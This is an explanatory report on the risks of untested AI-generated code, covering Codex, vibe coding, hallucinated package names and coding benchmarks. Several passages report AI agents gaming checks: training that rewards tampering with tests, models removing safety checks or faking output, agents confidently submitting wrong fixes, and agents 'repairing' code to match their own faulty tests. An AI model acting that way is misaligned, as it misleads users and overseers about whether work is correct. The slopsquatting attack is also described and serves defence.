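# Untested and poorly understood machine-generated code: the risks and the evidence

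## From GPT-3 to coding agents, and the argument for concern

Language models now write a large share of the world's new software. A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of text, and since code is text, the same training lets it write code. The code usually looks right, but it is sometimes wrong, and the person who asked for it may not test it properly or understand it well enough to notice. Programmers and researchers raised this concern about GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and a year later about Codex, its code-writing descendant. The concern has grown as the tools have moved from suggesting a line at a time to building whole applications.

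A prompt is the text a user gives a model, and a completion is the text the model adds. For example, a prompt might ask for a function that decides whether a year is a leap year, and the completion might check only whether the year is divisible by 4. This function looks right and gives the correct answer for 2023 and 2024, but it gives the wrong answer for 1900, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. A unit test is a small program that runs code on chosen inputs and checks the outputs. The function would pass unit tests on 2023 and 2024 but fail one on 1900.

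Other defects do no harm until somebody looks for them. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to make a program do what it should not. For example, if a login page pastes whatever a visitor types straight into a database command, it will work normally for honest visitors, but an attacker can get into the database by typing a command in place of a name. Security researchers keep two public lists of such flaws. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a catalogue of types of flaw, in which the login page's mistake is number 89, "SQL injection". Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a register of individual flaws in released software, such as the one that attackers exploited in the logging library Log4j in 2021. A program that somebody generates for private use can therefore contain many of the weaknesses in the CWE catalogue without appearing in the CVE register.

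### From completions to agents

OpenAI had not trained GPT-3 to program, but its researchers noticed that the model could write simple Python programs from docstrings, the short descriptions that programmers put at the top of a function. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) calls this ability rudimentary. The team then trained GPT models further on 159 gigabytes of Python files from 54 million public repositories on GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code, and named the result Codex. On a set of small programming problems that the team wrote to test the models, Codex solved 28.8% on the first attempt and GPT-3 solved none.

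GitHub put a production version of Codex into the code editor with Copilot, which it announced on 29 June 2021 and opened to paying subscribers a year later. Copilot was a code completion tool that proposed the next lines while a person typed. Each suggestion appeared on the person's screen, and they accepted, edited or rejected it.

With coding agents that stopped being a safe assumption. An agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats until it judges a task done. GitHub added an agent mode to Copilot in February 2025. In May it added a version that takes a written task, works on it in the cloud and comes back with a pull request, which is a set of changes that other people can review before it joins the main program. (OpenAI gave its own agent, launched the same month, the old name Codex, though it is a different product from the 2021 model.)

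Also in February 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described a way of working he called "vibe coding", in which one can "forget that the code even exists". He accepted every change without reading it and pasted error messages back to the model without comment, and the code grew beyond what he could easily follow. The term came to mean building software by describing the desired result and accepting the generated code with little or no review. Karpathy had recommended the practice for throwaway weekend projects. A month later, the startup investor Y Combinator reported that a quarter of the companies in its current batch had codebases that were 95% AI-generated, and by the summer professional engineers were vibe coding commercial products.

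### How much code models now write

Professional developers report that agents write about half of their code. Between May and July 2026, JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, asked over 15,000 professional developers about the code they had produced for work in the previous month. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) gives averages of 47% written entirely by agents, 38% written by the developer with some AI assistance, and 27% written by hand. (These add up to more than 100% because respondents chose among bands such as 21% to 40%, and the analysts used the midpoints.) Answers varied widely, with around 22% of developers leaving more than four-fifths of their code to agents and a similar number still writing most of theirs by hand.

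*AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026), by DX, which studies developer productivity, puts the AI-authored share of code at 51.9% in the second quarter of 2026, up from 27.4% in the first. The figures are based on reports from developers at over 400 companies and count code that AI generated and nobody substantially rewrote. Some of the increase may be an artefact of self-reporting. DX treats the share as an estimate of how much work developers delegate, and notes that people may overstate their use of AI where employers see it as a sign of good performance.

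Companies that sell the models report higher shares for their own code. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in 2024 (Semafor, *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated*, 2026). That figure covers only code that Google's engineers approved. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026 (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*). These firms have unusual access to the tools and a reason to advertise them, so their figures are a poor guide to the share at other companies. EconoTimes rightly points out in *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) that these counts all measure different things and that nobody has measured the share across the industry.

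GitHub's own statistics, which don't depend on anyone's memory, show that agents wrote the first draft of over 40% of the pull requests on the site in September 2026, up from 17% in March. Agents drafted 110 million pull requests that month, about six times as many as in March. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), which reports these figures, adds that they measure activity and don't show whether the software is any good.

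### The warnings of 2021

Chen and colleagues, who built Codex, included a hazard analysis in the paper they published with it, searching for factors that could lead the system to cause harm. The first hazard they discuss is over-reliance, which means accepting a tool's output more often than its accuracy warrants. They write that Codex may suggest solutions that "superficially appear correct" but do not do what the user intended, and their own experiments with faulty prompts and long instructions supported this concern. They thought this could affect novice programmers in particular and could have significant safety implications, depending on where the code was used. They concluded that safe use requires human oversight and vigilance.

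Chen and colleagues write that it is easy to remind users of a model's limitations in the documentation, but that experiments are needed to learn how to make sure people stay vigilant in practice, across different levels of experience, interface designs and tasks. They also suggest that as models become more capable, it may become harder to guard against "automation bias", the tendency to trust an automated system and stop checking it.

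They do not state the mechanism, but a plausible one is that programmers check suggestions less carefully as the suggestions improve. Someone who has accepted two hundred good suggestions in a row has much less reason to read the next one closely than someone who finds a fault in every second one. If so, a better model writes fewer defects, but users miss a larger fraction of them, and only measurement can settle which effect is bigger.

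The expectation about novices now looks less certain. In JetBrains' 2026 survey, about a quarter of senior developers generated over 80% of their code with agents. The share was smaller among juniors, who leaned more towards writing code themselves with assistance. However, the survey covered only professionals, so it left out people with no programming background who have taken up vibe coding. Heavy use of agents is also not necessarily over-reliance, since a senior developer may delegate a lot of code and check it well.

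In the same paper, Chen and colleagues write that "qualified operators" should review generated code before running or trusting it, and they list code review requirements and careful interface design among measures that may reduce harm. People who vibe code skip this review, and often aren't qualified to do it. A year later, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022), in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, described the framework OpenAI had built to find such hazards, and still called the safety impacts of models like Codex unknown or unexplored.

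Outside OpenAI, a programmer who blogs as mempko had raised a similar worry by the day of Copilot's release, in a post titled *Bugs Faster than the Speed of Thought*. The year before, mempko had asked GPT-3 to implement a C++ interface and was impressed, although some of the code plainly came from existing GitHub projects. Programmers already know that copying and pasting code spreads bugs. Mempko argues that Copilot's suggestions would be quicker to accept than a pasted snippet, would probably compile, and would need less correction by hand, and asks whether programmers will still review code carefully once they are used to it compiling.

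That question is still relevant. The post's numerical forecast is weaker. mempko cites an industry average of 15 to 50 bugs per thousand lines, from Steve McConnell's handbook *Code Complete*, and predicts that Copilot will exceed 50 because its training data includes so many poorly reviewed hobby projects. But McConnell's range describes production systems, which people have already tested and corrected to some extent, while a suggestion straight from a model has had no such checking. A fair comparison would measure both before checking, or both after it.

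### The argument

The warnings contain the pieces of a longer argument, which runs as follows.

1. Models write plausible code that is defective at a rate that matters.
2. The tests that people usually run on this code miss many of the defects.
3. Users accept much of the code without adequate checking.
4. People understand code they did not write less well than code they did, so they find and repair fewer of its faults later.
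5. No other safeguard makes up the difference.

Therefore software becomes less reliable and less secure than it would be if people had written it.

The conclusion compares machine-generated code with code written by people, who also write defective programs and tests that miss things. Even a high percentage of generated programs with vulnerabilities does not establish the conclusion without the percentage for people doing the same task.

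It helps to write the argument as a product. Let *d* be the number of defects per thousand lines when the code is first written. Let *t* be the fraction of those that tests catch, *r* the fraction of the remainder that the user catches before accepting the code, *m* the fraction of what is then left that maintainers find later, and *s* the fraction of the rest that every other safeguard removes. Then

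surviving defects = *d* × (1 − *t*) × (1 − *r*) × (1 − *m*) × (1 − *s*)

and the conclusion is that this number is larger for generated code than for human code.

Some invented figures show how these factors trade off. Suppose a programmer writes 40 defects per thousand lines, and tests, the programmer's own checking, later maintenance and other safeguards each remove half of the defects that reach them. That leaves 2.5. Now suppose a model writes only 20. Tests again catch half, but the user reads the code carelessly and catches a tenth, and maintainers who never understood the code find a fifth. If the other safeguards still remove half, 3.6 defects remain, more than in the programmer's code, even though the model wrote half as many. If the other safeguards instead remove four-fifths, about 1.4 remain, well below the programmer's 2.5.

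(Multiplying the fractions is a simplification, since it lets one set each of them without regard to the others. In practice the checks overlap: a defect subtle enough to get past the tests will often get past a reader as well.)

So a model could write fewer defects than a person and the conclusion could still be true. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2021 that future models might learn to produce more secure code than the average developer, though they called this far from certain. If that happened, the case for concern would be weaker, and it would depend on whether people check and understand generated code as well as they do their own. People have to think about each line of a function at least once to write it by hand, but not to accept it from a model. Every version of the argument also depends on the claim about other safeguards, because good enough automatic checking could compensate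 for careless users and for maintainers who don't understand the code.

The phrase "if people had written it" could mean an expert, an average developer, or the same user working without a model. For much vibe-coded software, the realistic alternative is that nobody would have written it. A buggy tool for one person's use may be better than no tool, but a buggy online shop that holds its customers' card details may well be worse than no shop.

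The other complication is that the product above gives defects per thousand lines, and models make it easy to produce more lines. DX found that the median pull request at the companies it studied grew from 44 lines in July 2025 to 72 in June 2026, an increase of about 64%. If the total number of lines rises by that much and the density of surviving defects falls by a quarter, the number of defects still rises by more than a fifth. Generated code could then have fewer defects per line than human code and still leave more defects in the software people use.

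## How a model comes to write code that looks right and is wrong

Plausible code looks correct because it follows the rules and conventions of its language, uses sensible variable names, and runs on ordinary inputs without an error message. It can still give wrong answers. Other wrong code fails to compile or crashes the first time someone runs it, so the user knows at once that it needs fixing.

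Chen and colleagues print eight attempts by Codex at a function that checks whether a number is prime, and mark five of them wrong. One of the five is obviously unfinished, containing only a note that the function still needs writing. The other four try possible divisors from 2 upwards and classify the number as prime if none divides it. This works for 2 and above, but for 1 there are no divisors to try, so all four classify 1 as prime, although the prompt included 1 as an example of a number that isn't.

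### Training on likely text

A language model gives a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. Training adjusts the model so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. For a text of *n* tokens, training tries to make this quantity small:

loss = −[log *p*(*x*₁) + log *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) + … + log *p*(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁)]

When a model is trained to predict code, its score doesn't depend on whether the code works. Suppose that three in ten of the leap-year functions in public code check only whether the year is divisible by 4. A model that predicted public code perfectly would then write the faulty version three times in ten, unless the prompt favoured one version. Code tools usually favour likelier continuations, so where a mistake is more common than the correct version, the model may make it nearly every time. More training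 on the same text won't fix this, because the mistakes are part of what the model learns to predict.

The loss also explains why wrong code looks so much like correct code. If an 80-token function uses "less than" where it should use "less than or equal to", it still matches the correct function on the other 79 tokens.

A good predictor also uses the surrounding code, including its errors, because a file with one careless error is more likely than average to contain another. Chen and colleagues therefore predicted that Codex would follow confused or insecure code with more of the same, even if it could write better code.

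### Three results from the Codex paper

They tested the prediction on HumanEval, their set of small programming problems. For 30 of the problems, they wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as an off-by-one count or a single wrong character. They then gave the models 158 problems, each preceded by three examples with correct solutions, three with buggy solutions, or no examples. The models wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones. Telling the models to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs narrowed the gap only slightly. The gap was wider for larger models.

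The score after correct examples shows what the models could do, so inability does not explain the extra bugs. Chen and colleagues call this misalignment, where the model can do what the user wants, can recognise that the user wants it, and does something else. They assumed the second condition was met because they thought a little extra training would teach the model to recognise the instruction, but they did not test this. They think it unlikely that the models did worse because buggy examples were unfamiliar, since GitHub is full of such code. The trend with size also counts against that explanation, because one would expect larger models to be less affected by unfamiliar examples but better at picking up the quality of the code around them.

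Codex also did badly on long instructions. The team wrote requests that chained together operations from a set of 13 simple ones, such as converting text to lower case or removing every third character. Each added operation cut the pass rate by a factor of 2 to 3, so going from one operation to five cuts it by a factor of 16 to 81. A programmer who can chain two such operations can chain ten, so the difficulty lay in keeping track of the chain rather than in any one step.

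The paper's `do_work` example shows Codex losing track of what it was asked to do. The prompt asks for a function that takes four numbers, x, y, z and w, adds 3 to y, subtracts 4 from both x and w, and returns the product of all four. Codex's first two lines, `t = y + 3` and `u = x - 4`, are right. The third should subtract 4 from w, but Codex wrote `v = z * w`. The last line, `return v`, returns that product and ignores t and u. With x = 5, y = 1, z = 2 and w = 6, the answer should be 1 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 16, but the function returns 12. It doesn't crash, and each line resembles part of the request. A careful reader would notice that t and u are never used, as would many automatic checkers.

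### Simple, stupid bugs

If models reproduce common mistakes, they should repeat specific bugs that programmers have written. In *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) tested this with 16,899 bugs and their corrections from the histories of popular Java projects. Each bug was confined to a single statement, such as a wrong variable name, and was easy to fix once found. The researchers gave nine models the code before each faulty statement, let the models continue it, and compared the result with both the bug and its correction.

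The largest Codex model reproduced the bug 4,452 times and wrote the correction 2,267 times. In the other 60% of cases it wrote something else. The researchers read a sample of 401 of these and judged about 90% to be wrong in some other way. All nine models reproduced bugs more often than they wrote corrections, by a factor of 1.3 to 2.1.

Every prompt came from a place where a programmer had already made a mistake, so the 2,267 corrections are cases where the model did better than the programmer. The study has no matching set of places where the programmer was right and the model might be wrong, so it does not show that Codex makes more mistakes than people.

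It is better evidence about the mechanism. Projects had corrected all of these bugs by February 2019, and OpenAI collected Codex's training files after that, so a model that had only memorised the files should have favoured the corrections. Codex presumably learned the mistakes from similar ones elsewhere. It also gave the bugs and the corrections about the same probability, so those probabilities don't help to tell them apart.

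Programmers also tended to take longer to find and fix the bugs that Codex reproduced. Those bugs had lasted for a median of 265 commits (saved changes to the project), against 106 for the ones it corrected.

As with the buggy examples, the context affected the output. Adding one descriptive comment before the statement lowered the ratio of bugs to corrections from 1.96 to 1.03. The researchers had generated these comments from the corrected code, which may have revealed the fix, but comments generated from the buggy code still lowered the ratio to about 1.6.

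### Packages that do not exist

Most programs rely on packages, bundles of code that other people have published. Programmers install them by name from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes name packages that don't exist, and the names are usually well formed. For example, TrendAI's *Slopsquatting When AI Agents Hallucinate Malicious Packages* describes models joining familiar pieces such as "graph" and "orm" into a name that sounds real.

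Normally this is a visible failure, because the installation stops with an error. But anyone can register an unused name. An attacker can put questions to a model, note the names it invents, and publish malicious code under one of them. The next user who gets that suggestion will install the package without any error and run the attacker's code. The security researcher Bar Lanyado showed that people do install such packages. Lanyado published a harmless one under a name that models kept inventing, "huggingface-cli", and counted 30,000 downloads in three months, as the developer Simon Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, reports. (Some of those may have been automated copying by mirror sites.)

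Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models name packages that do not exist. They generated 576,000 pieces of code with 16 models and checked the packages the models named against the registries' lists. Of the 2.23 million mentions, 19.7% were of packages that did not exist, under 205,474 different names. The researchers then took 500 of the prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. Of the invented names, 43% came back all ten times and 39% never did. Restricting the models to their likelier tokens did not lower the rate of invented names. So a model often repeats an invented name when given the same prompt, which lets an attacker predict which name to register.

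Three of the four models the team tested on this could pick out their own invented names with over 75% accuracy when asked, so here too a model could have done better than it did.

In April 2026 Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models.

| Study | Model | Mentions of packages that do not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Spracklen and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 3.59% |
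| | GPT-4 | 4.05% |
| | GPT-3.5 | 5.76% |
| | DeepSeek 1B (best open model) | 13.63% |
| | Average of open models | 21.7% |
| Churilov | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% |
| | DeepSeek V3.2 (open) | 4.80% |
| | GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% |

The best rate hardly moved in two years, while the one open model in the newer group did far better than the open models of 2024. The comparison is rough, since Spracklen and colleagues got most of their names by asking the models which packages the code needed, and Churilov took them from the code and its installation commands. Churilov's five are also not the strongest models now available. (The 2026 figures come from a revision in November. Earlier versions of the paper gave 4.62% to 6.10%, partly because they counted some correct import statements as inventions.)

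All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' products. So far this seems to be rare. Of the 2,282 names that Churilov's models invented, people registered 25 within about six months, at least one of them with malware.

Models invent fewer package names when they can look them up. TrendAI found that coding agents with web search invented about half as many. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small, and found that retrieving package information cut the rate of invented names for Python from 24.7% to 11.5%. But checking that a name exists doesn't protect against an invented name that an attacker has already registered.

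### What has changed since 2021

Predicting the next token is now only the first stage of training. Developers also have models write programs, run tests on them, and adjust the model to make the passing programs more likely. Training then takes into account whether the code works, which the original loss did not measure, but only as far as the tests can detect it. It also rewards any other way of passing, including tampering with the tests. Agents also get error messages while they work and can use them to correct mistakes.

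Coding agents' benchmark scores have risen sharply. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, which an agent must fix so that the project's tests pass. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that the best system had reached 97% by September 2026. That figure probably overstates the agents' ability somewhat. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February because its problems were increasingly turning up in training data.

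Error messages help models most with the mistakes that the messages report. In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026) had 16 models write C programs for 699 tasks, with and without a compiler. The models ranged from 135 million to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and those with the compiler could use its error messages for up to five attempts. The compiler raised the share of programs that compiled by between 5 and 79 percentage points, depending on the model. On the tasks where it helped, syntax errors fell by 75% and references to undefined things by 87%. However, the programs came no closer in meaning to the reference solutions. This is only weak evidence about correctness, because the researchers used an automatic similarity score and did not test whether the programs gave the right answers.

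Mistakes of logic can make up most of the errors that remain after a model has seen the compiler's messages, but the share varies by model. In *Enhancing SLMs for Sustainable Code Optimization in Radio-Astronomy* (2026), wrong logic accounted for 70% of the remaining errors of Qwen3-Coder-Next but only 20% of those of the much smaller Qwen3-4B, whose most common problem was syntax. Another small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, was at 50%, so the link with model size is loose. Earlier models also made mistakes of understanding. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024) attributed 21% of the buggy samples from three of them to misreading the request.

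### Whether the remaining errors are harder to see

Some programmers go further and say that newer models write code that hides its failures. The head of Carrington Labs, which builds risk models for lenders, wrote in *IEEE Spectrum* that bad syntax used to be the most common problem with AI assistants. According to an extract that birdwatcher (2026) reposted, newer models such as GPT-5 often produce code that seems to run but doesn't do its job, because they have removed safety checks or made up output in the right format. *AIRA* (2026), which proposes a way to audit generated code, describes the same pattern in programs that catch an error and continue as if nothing had happened.

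Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) describes how a developer asked Claude for help with a crash in a program called Vendetect. Claude blamed a complicated function and submitted a fix. The reviewer, who had written that function, found the explanation plausible, and the crash was gone, but the program's output was now empty.

When error feedback removes compile errors, silent failures (programs that compile but give wrong answers) make up a larger share of the failures that remain. This follows almost entirely from arithmetic. The stronger claim, that users meet more silent failures than they used to, needs evidence. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 30 don't compile and 20 fail silently, and error feedback then gets all 30 to compile. If those 30 all turn out correct, 20 silent failures remain and the user is better off. If 10 of them also had faulty logic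 that the compiler error had been masking, 30 silent failures remain. The user then has fewer wrong programs than before (30 instead of 50) but more wrong programs that look right (30 instead of 20).

In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times each on 50 of the SWE-bench Verified problems. Mehta's rates give a simple measure of silent failure, the share of failed runs in which the agent still submitted a fix.

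| Model | Handed in a fix | Fix passed the tests | Failed runs that still handed in a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | about 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | about 99% |

Llama 4, the weakest of the four models, almost always submitted an answer, so its failures were less visible than those of Gemini, which solved far more tasks but often failed by not finishing. This is evidence against the idea that failures become more silent as models improve. How visible the failures are seems to depend more on how readily a model stops without an answer than on how good it is. Four models are too few to settle this, and all four are now well behind the best.

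The wrong fixes were also consistent. On 19 of the 50 problems, GPT-5 submitted a wrong fix all five times. Its five attempts at a problem were far more similar to each other than fixes for unrelated problems were. It was misreading the problem in much the same way each time, so a user who reruns an agent and gets a similar answer has only weak evidence that the answer is right.

Security flaws like the one in the login page are silent failures too. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) sorts 170 cases from agents' code into protections the agent left out, protections that were too weak, and flaws the agent introduced.

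*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on current agents. It tested ten, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 73 features from real projects. It split each feature into 2 to 10 stages, in the order the projects' developers had built them. An agent built the first stage and then extended its own code, without being told whether earlier stages had passed the hidden tests. The agents passed 62.7% of first stages, but only 28.5% of their finished features worked as a whole. For Claude Opus 5.5, the best of them, the figures were 83.6% and 49.3%.

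This is a great advance on Codex, which struggled with chains of one-line operations, whereas a typical stage here took the original developers over 400 lines. But earlier mistakes still cause failures. Agents passed the tests of a stage's new behaviour 70.2% of the time when they had passed the previous stage, and 22.6% when they had failed it. The Codex team planted errors, but these errors were the agents' own, so some of the difference must come from hard features being hard at every stage. However, Wang and colleagues also found defects carried over from earlier stages in 72.9% of the later stages that failed.

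In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. The agents tested their work, but their tests rarely went back to earlier stages. The study didn't measure whether a person reading the code would have noticed more of the errors.

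## What passing tests does and does not show

Programmers can mean very different things when they say they have tested some code. They may mean only that it ran without an error message, or that it gave the right answers on the few examples they had in mind. They may mean that it passed an independent test suite, which somebody else wrote from the description of the task. Or they may mean that people have used it for months on real data and fixed the faults that turned up. A vibe coder often stops once the program runs and a few examples work. Most research uses independent test suites, so "correct" in a study usually means more than "it works" does in everyday use, but less than it would after months of real use. (Ordinary tests also check what a program should do and seldom what an attacker could make it do.)

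### A function that passes three tests

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, print a function that ChatGPT wrote to return the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. In essence it does this:

```
def common(a, b):
    shared = sorted(set(a) & set(b))
    return list(set(shared))
```

A set is a collection without repeats, and `&` gives the elements two sets share. The variable `shared` already holds the right answer, but the last line needlessly turns it back into a set, and sets don't keep their elements in order.

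| Lists | Right answer | Function returns |
|---|---|---|
| [4, 3, 2, 8] and [] | [] | [] |
| [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2] | [2, 3] | [2, 3] |
| [4, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2, 4] | [2, 3, 4] | [2, 3, 4] |
| [6, 8, 1] and [6, 8, 1] | [1, 6, 8] | [8, 1, 6] |

The first three tests are reasonable, but the function passes them by luck. Python places whole numbers in a small set by their remainder on division by 8, so 2, 3 and 4 come out in order, while 8 has remainder 0 and comes out first. The function would pass a hundred more tests if they used only the numbers 0 to 7.

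### HumanEval and pass@k

The three tests that the function passes come from HumanEval, the problem set that Chen and colleagues wrote to evaluate Codex. It has 164 problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. The model gets the first line of a function and its docstring and writes the rest, and an answer counts as correct if it passes all the tests. The team scored answers by running them rather than by comparing their text with a reference solution, because wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones did.

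A model can give a different answer each time it gets the same prompt. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* answers passes. To estimate it, researchers generate *n* answers, count the number *c* that pass, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The fraction is the chance that all *k* chosen answers are failures. Suppose that 3 of 10 answers pass. For *k* = 1, pass@k is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For *k* = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five answers, and 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@k is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92.

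A user who takes the first answer has a 30% chance of getting a correct one. To get the 92%, someone has to generate five answers and identify a correct one, which pass@k assumes the tests will do. A version of Codex with extra training on correct functions solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one answer per problem. With 100 answers per problem and the tests to choose between them, it solved 77.5%. When the team instead chose the answer with the highest average probability per token, which a user could do without tests, it solved 44.5%.

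An agent that retries until the tests pass is using them to choose in the same way. How far the user can trust the result depends on the tests and also on the model. If a fraction *p* of the model's programs are correct, and a fraction *f* of its wrong programs pass the tests anyway, then the chance that a passing program is correct is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

If 20% of incorrect solutions pass the tests (*f* = 0.2), code that passes is 95% likely to be correct on a task the model gets right four times in five, but only 56% likely on a task it gets right once in five. Passing the same tests therefore gives less assurance on harder tasks. If each attempt is independent, retrying makes the agent more likely to end up with code that passes, but on the harder task that code is still only 56% likely to be correct.

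### What stronger tests caught

For HumanEval, one can estimate *f* from the results of Liu and colleagues. They had ChatGPT suggest about 30 inputs per problem and used a program to vary them, for instance by adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list. They then compared each model's output with that of a reference solution they had carefully checked. This framework, EvalPlus, raised the average number of tests per problem from 9.6 to 764. (The 9.6 is their own count for the original set.)

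GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2% under the stronger tests. They showed that 39 of its 164 programs, one for each problem, were wrong, and 20 of those 39 had passed the original tests. So had 16 of ChatGPT's 60 wrong programs and 8 of the 116 from StarCoder, a much weaker model. The original tests probably missed a larger share of the better models' wrong programs because a weak model gets even obvious cases wrong, while a good one fails mainly on cases that the test writers also overlooked. If so, a better model writes fewer defects, but a given set of tests catches a smaller fraction of them. The pattern isn't strict, since only 7 of the 54 wrong programs from one model about as good as ChatGPT had passed the original tests.

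The choice of tests mattered more than the number. Liu and colleagues picked about 16 tests per problem that lowered GPT-4's score to 78.0%, almost as far as all 764 did. But when they chose tests only for branch coverage, making sure they ran every branch of the code that the full suite ran, GPT-4 still scored 86.0%. Many teams use coverage to judge whether they have tested enough. The faulty `common` function has no branches, so a single test would give it full branch coverage.

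These results are out of date as a measure of current models. Kadam describes HumanEval as saturated and says that the EvalPlus version is near its ceiling and that its problems have probably got into training data.

### When the benchmark runs out

Researchers moved on to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems whose tests the agent doesn't see. In February 2026 its organisers ran current models through the same simple agent, and the best, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 76.8% (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). The leading system scored 97% seven months later.

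OpenAI dropped the benchmark because of flawed problems as well as leaked ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model could not solve consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Most of the flaws make correct fixes fail. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.

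The audit is also a reason to doubt the 97%. OpenAI considers the flawed problems, about 82 or 16% of the benchmark, extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. A system that scores 97% fails only 15 problems, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. It could have guessed some of the missing details from each project's conventions, but it had probably also seen many of the published fixes. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 recalled, from a project's release notes, a parameter that the tests required but the problem description didn't specify. Every leading model it probed could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions.

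OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited that benchmark too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Many of these flaws again make models look worse than they are, but for 9.4% of the tasks the reviewers' most common complaint was that the tests covered too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

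### What maintainers would accept

A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to merge, look at more than the tests. Four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nearly all of these patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and they didn't know who had written any of the patches. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, which shows how much such judgements vary. Adjusted for this, their rejection rate for the machine-written patches that passed was still about half.

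Some of those patches did not fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards, so tests missed actual defects in fewer than half. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can respond to comments and try again. All five models are now more than a year old.

Verbose or badly organised code still matters because somebody has to change it later. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents built 36 programs in a total of 196 stages, extending their own earlier code at each stage. Unlike the agents in FeatureArc, they started from an empty folder and chose the design themselves. They saw the specification and some examples but no tests.

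The best model, GPT-5.5, passed the core tests, which cover behaviour stated outright in the specification, at 66.8% of stages. It passed all of the new tests at 28.1% of stages, and passed both the new tests and every test from earlier stages at only 14.8%. The same code therefore counts as correct at about two-thirds of stages or one-seventh, depending on which tests are used. No agent completed any of the 36 programs with every test passing.

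The researchers also measured how far the logic of each program piled up in a few complicated functions, which they call structural erosion. They gave each function a weight:

weight = complexity × √(lines of code)

Complexity here is the number of independent paths through a function, roughly one more than the number of decisions in it. Erosion is the share of a program's total weight that comes from functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with complexity 16 and 25 lines, which weighs 80, and five functions that each have complexity 2 and 16 lines and weigh 8. Its erosion is 80/120, or 67%.

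The agents' code averaged 68%, compared with 34% for 473 open-source Python projects. Erosion rose over time in 77% of the agents' runs and 53% of the projects. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 by adding near-identical branches for each new option. When agents were told to avoid bloat, their code started cleaner but generally decayed about as fast, and GPT-5.5 passed fewer stages.

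Orlanski and colleagues also report that erosion grew five times as fast per step in agents' code as in human projects. This comparison seems unfair to the agents because each of their steps added a whole feature, while a step in a human project can be a one-line correction. The difference in the averages is better evidence. It supports the premise about maintenance more than the one about tests, since a program can pass the same tests whether its logic is in one function or twenty.

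### Tests that the model writes

Agents often write the tests as well as the code. A test's expected answer depends on what its writer thinks the program should do. If a model writes a leap-year function that wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year, it may make the same mistake in the test, and the function will pass. If somebody later corrects the function, the test will fail, and an agent may "repair" the function by putting the mistake back.

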